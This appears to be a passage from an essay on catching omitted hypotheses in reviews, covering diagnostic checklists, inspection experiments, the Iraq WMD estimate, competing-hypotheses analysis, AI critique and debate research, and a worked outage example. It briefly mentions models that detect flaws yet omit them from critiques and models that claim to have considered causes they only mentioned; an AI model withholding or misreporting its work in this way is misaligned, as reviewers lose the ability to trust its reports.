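A checklist gives reviewers a second list, written before the case arose. Ely, Graber and Croskerry (2011), in *Checklists to reduce diagnostic errors*, propose three kinds for doctors: a general one that prompts them to reflect on their thinking, one that lists possible diagnoses for a symptom, and one that lists common pitfalls for particular diseases. Only the list of diagnoses directly supplies missing hypotheses. Ely and colleagues argue that specific checklists could force doctors to consider the diagnoses they must not miss, which are often unlikely but dangerous to overlook.

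Ely and Graber later tested such lists in a small trial, *Checklists to prevent diagnostic errors* (2015), with 14 physicians and 100 patients. After examining a patient, physicians in the checklist group read aloud a list of diagnoses for the main symptom. This clearly led them to consider more diagnoses, an average of 6.5 per patient compared with 3.4 in the other group. Their diagnostic error rate was also lower, at 11.2 percent compared with 17.8 percent, but with only 17 errors in total, the difference could easily be due to chance.

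A later experiment by Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested what happens when a checklist omits the correct diagnosis. Ninety advanced medical students worked through six simulated cases. Some received a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which contained the correct one in only half of their cases.

| Help given | Correct diagnoses |
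|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| List that included the correct diagnosis | 75% |
| List that omitted the correct diagnosis | 43% |

The 6-point loss from an incomplete list could be due to chance, but the 26-point gain from a complete one is much too large to be. If both figures are right, a checklist improves accuracy overall as long as it contains the true answer in more than about 19 percent of cases (6 ÷ (6 + 26)). A good checklist of past outages should easily pass that threshold, but it will help least with a cause the company has never seen.

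*Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) tested checklists against a more active method. Forty-eight graduate students looked for faults in documents that describe what a program should do. Some read without guidance, some used a checklist, and others followed a scenario, a set of questions and steps for finding one class of fault. In each three-person scenario team, one student looked for inconsistent data, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

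The scenario readers found more faults than the other two groups. They were better at finding the faults their scenarios targeted and no worse at finding others. The checklist readers did no better than those without guidance. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers and got the same ranking. But *A replicated experiment to assess requirements inspection techniques* (Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997), an independent replication, found no advantage for scenarios, so the method's benefit is uncertain.

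All three experiments found that team meetings did not increase the number of faults found. Teams discovered some new faults at the meetings but dropped about as many that individuals had already found. A team that reviews briefings should therefore merge its written lists before discussing them, so that it doesn't lose one person's unusual idea in conversation.

The checklists may have failed in software and helped in medicine because an inspection checklist contains general questions about a document, while a diagnostic checklist lists specific diagnoses to consider. Scenarios help in a different way, by making readers work through the material, which can lead them to a gap that nobody listed in advance. However, a list of causes has fewer signs of its own gaps than a requirements document, which often contains clues such as an alarm with no rule for when it should sound.

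### The explanation missing from the Iraq estimate

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and probably had a stock of chemical weapons. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched for these weapons but found no stockpiles and no sign of a revived nuclear programme. It concluded that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his stocks in 1991 because he wanted an end to United Nations sanctions, but had kept up the appearance of having weapons to deter enemies such as Iran.

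The *Case Study* of Iraq in the WMD Commission's 2005 Robb-Silberman report found that the agencies "failed even to consider the possibility" of such a decision. In 12 years, they produced no analysis that examined it. A 1993 estimate of Saddam's prospects listed among its assumptions that he would not fully comply with United Nations resolutions, which ruled out the hypothesis before the analysis began.

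Iraq's government repeatedly said that it had destroyed the weapons, and several human sources told US intelligence the same thing before the war. One source said Iraq would never admit to having no weapons because that would be like suicide in the Middle East. Officers tended to treat such reports as disinformation. A second list compiled from the sources' own statements would have included the missing hypothesis.

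Getting anyone to take the idea seriously was harder. The senior intelligence officer for the region told the WMD Commission that it would have been very difficult to publish it even as a "red-team" exercise, in which analysts deliberately argue against the accepted view. According to an article from the Arms Control Association, workshops tried to anticipate new behaviour by Iraq, but very few participants suggested that Iraq was largely passive, and those who did apparently had little influence on the published analysis.

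Listing an alternative doesn't guarantee that anyone will evaluate it fairly. Analysts knew that Iraq's aluminium tubes might be for ordinary rockets, and the tubes matched the dimensions and material of rockets Iraq had declared in 1996. Most agencies still concluded that the tubes were for enriching uranium and dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story.

The Commission judged that analysts would probably still have concluded that Saddam had kept his weapons even if they had considered the missing hypothesis. Perhaps only six or seven senior officials knew of his decision not to keep them, and his obstruction of inspectors made him look guilty. Discussing the hypothesis seriously would at least have warned policymakers that another explanation was possible. It would also have given analysts a competing explanation for the lack of evidence, which they had been treating as a sign of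 concealment.

### Rules and matrices for alternatives

After the Iraq failure, ODNI formalized standards for analysis in a directive first issued in 2007. The current version requires reports to "identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses", especially when an unlikely event could have a large impact. Reports should also name indicators, which are observations that would make an alternative more or less likely. The directive's scale of probability terms includes "remote" for 1 to 5 percent, so an analyst could use that term for a 3 percent chance that Saddam had disarmed.

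However, the word "plausible" means that a report could meet the standard while omitting the true explanation, if analysts judged that explanation implausible. The senior officer's account suggests that most analysts would have done so in 2002. The directive also relies on reviewers to grade finished reports. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* points out that this assumes people can apply the standards consistently and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgements. Two graders who disagree about which explanations are plausible will also disagree about whether a report has omitted one.

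Intelligence agencies also teach a method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, or ACH, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. Analysts list all the hypotheses, put them in the columns of a table and put the evidence in the rows. They mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis, then favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Applied to the outage briefing, the method might give this:

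| Evidence | Faulty release | Too many connections | Failing disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release went out the previous evening | consistent | neutral | neutral |
| Disks report no errors | neutral | neutral | inconsistent |
| Log reports that certificate verification failed | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| Inconsistent items | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Without the log line, the totals would be 0, 0 and 1. The line adds one to every column, so it doesn't change the ranking, just as it didn't change the probabilities under Bayes' rule. But a row that is inconsistent with every column strongly suggests that a column is missing, so a reviewer should look for such rows before adding up the totals.

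Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, ran one of the few controlled tests of ACH with working analysts. They randomly assigned 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation to two groups and trained one group in ACH. Each analyst received 12 pieces of evidence about a captured man and had to judge which of four tribes he belonged to. According to Bayes' rule, the correct answer was a tribe with a 46 percent probability. In the ACH group, 36 percent chose it, compared with 33 percent in the other group.

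The trained analysts paid more attention to how well each piece of evidence separated the hypotheses. But only 3 of the 25 used the tribes' shares of the population, which affected the right answer. Of the 25 analysts without training, 13 used them. ACH has no step for including these starting probabilities. Nine of the trained analysts also reached a conclusion that did not match their own table.

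Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, had already analysed the probabilities from the same experiment and found the ACH group slightly less accurate. Accuracy did improve when they adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up properly, then averaged them across analysts.

These results are little evidence about missing hypotheses, because the task named all four tribes. Real analysts have to think of the hypotheses themselves, and ACH does little more than tell them to do so. Dhami and colleagues review two earlier studies by Kretz and colleagues that counted the hypotheses people produced. ACH did not consistently beat two other techniques, but the participants were only 27 junior engineers, some of whom already knew ACH. There is therefore no good evidence that ACH makes people think of more hypotheses.

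### Critics, debaters and challengers

A person or model can look for flaws in the draft instead of writing a separate list. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to critique summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50 percent more flaws. Some critiques pointed out missing information, but people could check those against the original passage, so the study concerned omitted facts rather than omitted hypotheses. The researchers also found signs that models could detect flaws they left out of their critiques.

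*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a critic trained partly on programs into which people had inserted bugs. The critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. Developers could similarly train a critic on summaries from which people had removed hypotheses. It would learn to restore the kinds of hypotheses that people think of removing.

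*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two models argue in front of a judge, so that each benefits from exposing the other's mistakes. Whether a debater also benefits from naming an omission depends on the rules. Suppose one model has to argue that a faulty release caused the outage, and the other that too many connections did. If the judge must choose between these two explanations, neither model gains by mentioning the certificate.

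In one of the best-known experiments on debate, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave judges two possible answers to a question about a story that only the debaters could read (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*). Human judges chose correctly 88 percent of the time after a debate and 60 percent of the time without help. One of the two answers was always right, so the experiment could not test whether debate reveals a missing answer. The debaters could quote the story, but no document lists the true causes of an outage. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat unaided judging when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but results were mixed when they didn't.

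Debating the list itself would work better for this purpose. One model would defend the claim that the briefing is complete enough for the engineer's decision, and the other, the attacker, would win by naming a cause worth adding. This would give the attacker a reason to look for omissions but also to exaggerate them, since there is always another conceivable cause. To help the judge, the rules could require the attacker to suggest a quick test. For example, an engineer who can't estimate how likely it is that a certificate has expired can look up its end date in a minute.

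MAI-DxO has a role similar to this attacker, "Dr. Challenger", which looks for signs that the panel is fixed on its first idea, points out contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis. None of the five versions that Nori and colleagues compared removes this role. The versions differ in whether the system can ask questions or order tests, whether it has a budget, and how many panels it uses. After reading cases where the panel and the plain model disagreed, the researchers credited Dr. Challenger and the role that keeps the list of diagnoses. This is much weaker evidence than comparing the system with and without Dr. Challenger.

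Their main example actually favours the role that lists diagnoses. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. The plain model settled on an antibiotic's side effects and ordered $3,431 of care without reaching the right diagnosis. In the panel, the listing role, "Dr. Hypothesis", suggested a poison from inside the hospital in the first round, before there was a leading diagnosis to challenge. The panel solved the case for $795.

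A newer version of the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). But comparing the whole system with doctors can't show what the challenger contributes.

*Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026) does provide such a comparison for another medical system, DxChain. The researchers added the system's parts one at a time and tested each version on 1,000 heart patients. The last part was a debate between an "angel" and a "devil". The F1 in the table covers the whole list of diagnoses and counts entries with a similar meaning as matches.

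| Parts in use | Main diagnosis correct | F1 for all diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 74.1% | 32.0% |
| Full patient profile added | 75.4% | 39.0% |
| Step-by-step planning added | 86.7% | 44.5% |
| Debate added | 86.3% | 47.5% |

Debate improved the list of diagnoses by 3 points and left the main diagnosis about the same. It may have added missing diagnoses, removed wrong ones, or both. The full patient profile improved the list by 7 points. For the outage, that suggests collecting all the logs before using a second model to debate them.

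### Disclosing what the author searched and dropped

A list of causes doesn't show whether the author rejected the missing causes or never thought of them. For example, the 2002 estimate on Iraq discussed unmanned aircraft only as a possible means of spreading biological weapons. An analyst later explained that the estimate left out other uses because its purpose was to cover weapons programmes. The WMD Commission objected that readers would think the agencies had considered those uses and rejected them.

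Scientists who review the evidence on a medical question already have a rule for this. The PRISMA 2020 guidelines ask them to cite studies that seemed to qualify but that they excluded, and to explain why. The outage briefing could include a similar note:

- **Searched:** release history, connection counts, disk reports.
- **Not searched:** database log, firewall changes, certificate dates.
- **Considered and dropped:** the nightly backup, because it ends by itself.

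The second line shows where the author did not look. The log is an obvious place to start, so an engineer who reads this doesn't need to think of an expired certificate first.

The note can be wrong because the model writes it. A model can write that it considered a cause when it only mentioned it, and models that stopped too early on the HypoSpace puzzles gave reasons that made their lists sound complete. The software that runs the model can record which files the model opened, so that part of the note should come from the software's record. Nobody can verify the line about dropped causes in the same way, but it gives a reviewer specific claims to dispute, such as the claim that the backup ends by itself.

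Disclosure also has drawbacks. Naming a dropped cause can make it seem more likely than it is, as support theory predicts, and a long list of rejected causes takes time to read. The author could apply the expected-loss rule again and name in the note only the dropped causes that would matter most if dropping them were a mistake.

### Testing a review with planted omissions

To test whether any of these procedures works, a company can take 40 old briefings whose lists of causes seem complete enough, remove one important cause from 20 of them, and give all 40 to reviewers who don't know which ones were changed. Reviewers should get credit only for naming the missing cause or a category that would lead an engineer to it, not for a general comment that other causes are possible.

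Suppose the reviewers find 6 of the 20 planted omissions and wrongly report an important omission in 4 of the 20 sound briefings. The catch rate is 30 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 12 to 54 percent, and the false-alarm rate is 20 percent, with an interval from 6 to 44 percent. The intervals are wide because there are so few cases, and they overlap so much that the reviewers may be no more likely to flag a damaged briefing than a sound one. Naming the right cause is better evidence than a flag, because a reviewer is unlikely to guess it by luck.

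Comparing two procedures takes even more cases. If reviewers who wrote their own lists first caught 12 of another 20 planted omissions, the catch rate would have doubled. But a difference at least that large would occur about 11 percent of the time even if the procedures were equally good.

Reviewers probably catch planted omissions more often than real ones. An experimenter can only remove a hypothesis that somebody has already thought of, so reviewers will tend to think of it too. With a real omission, the author and perhaps the author's colleagues have already missed the hypothesis. Removing a hypothesis can also leave clues, such as probabilities that no longer add up to 100 percent or a recommended test that fits none of the remaining hypotheses. Reviewers who know they are being tested may also search harder, although people sometimes take less care when nothing is at stake.

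Past briefings with real omissions make a more realistic test. In the invented company's records, the first briefing missed the true cause in 6 of 40 outages, and the company now knows what those causes were. It could give those six briefings, with the evidence available at the time, to reviewers who don't remember the outages. However, six cases are too few for a precise estimate. If reviewers caught 2 of the 6 omissions, the 95 percent confidence interval for their detection rate would run from 4 to 78 percent.

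### Reviewing the outage briefing

For the outage, a second engineer could start with the raw evidence and ten minutes, without seeing the briefing. To avoid relying on memory alone, the engineer follows one connection from start to finish and writes down what could stop it at each step. This borrows the idea of scenario reading. Afterwards, the engineer compares the result with the briefing:

| Step | What could stop it | In the briefing? |
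|---|---|---|
| A server looks up the database's address | Wrong address record | no |
| The request crosses the network | Changed firewall rule, cut cable | no |
| The database proves its identity | Expired certificate, wrong server clock | no |
| The database accepts another connection | Too many connections | yes |
| The database reads its files | Failing disk | yes |

A faulty release could break any of these steps, so it doesn't need its own row. The briefing lists no specific cause of failure for the first three steps. Even an engineer who had forgotten about certificates would see that nothing on the list explains a failed identity check. It could also help to ask what might change at two in the morning without anybody touching the system. Scheduled jobs and expiry dates are natural answers.

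The engineer only has to add the causes in the table that pass the expected-loss rule to the briefing, which includes the expired certificate but not the cut cable. A second model that has not seen the briefing could check the table for missing steps, and a challenger could propose the quickest test for each cause the engineer adds. If the certificate's end date has passed, the engineer has probably found the cause.

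Whether this review is worth ten minutes depends on how often it finds an omitted cause. The invented company loses an average of 75 minutes per outage to omitted causes, so a review that catches 30 percent of them saves an average of 22.5 minutes. If the review also adds two wrong causes that take 5 minutes each to check, it takes 20 minutes in total, and the net saving is only 2.5 minutes.

With only 20 planted omissions, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 12 percent, which would save 9 minutes, to 54 percent, which would save 41. If reviewers caught 24 of 80 planted omissions, the interval would narrow to about 20 to 41 percent, and the saving would be between 15 and 31 minutes. That would justify the ten-minute review but would not show that it is worth 20 minutes, so the company should also try to reduce the number of wrong causes that reviewers add.
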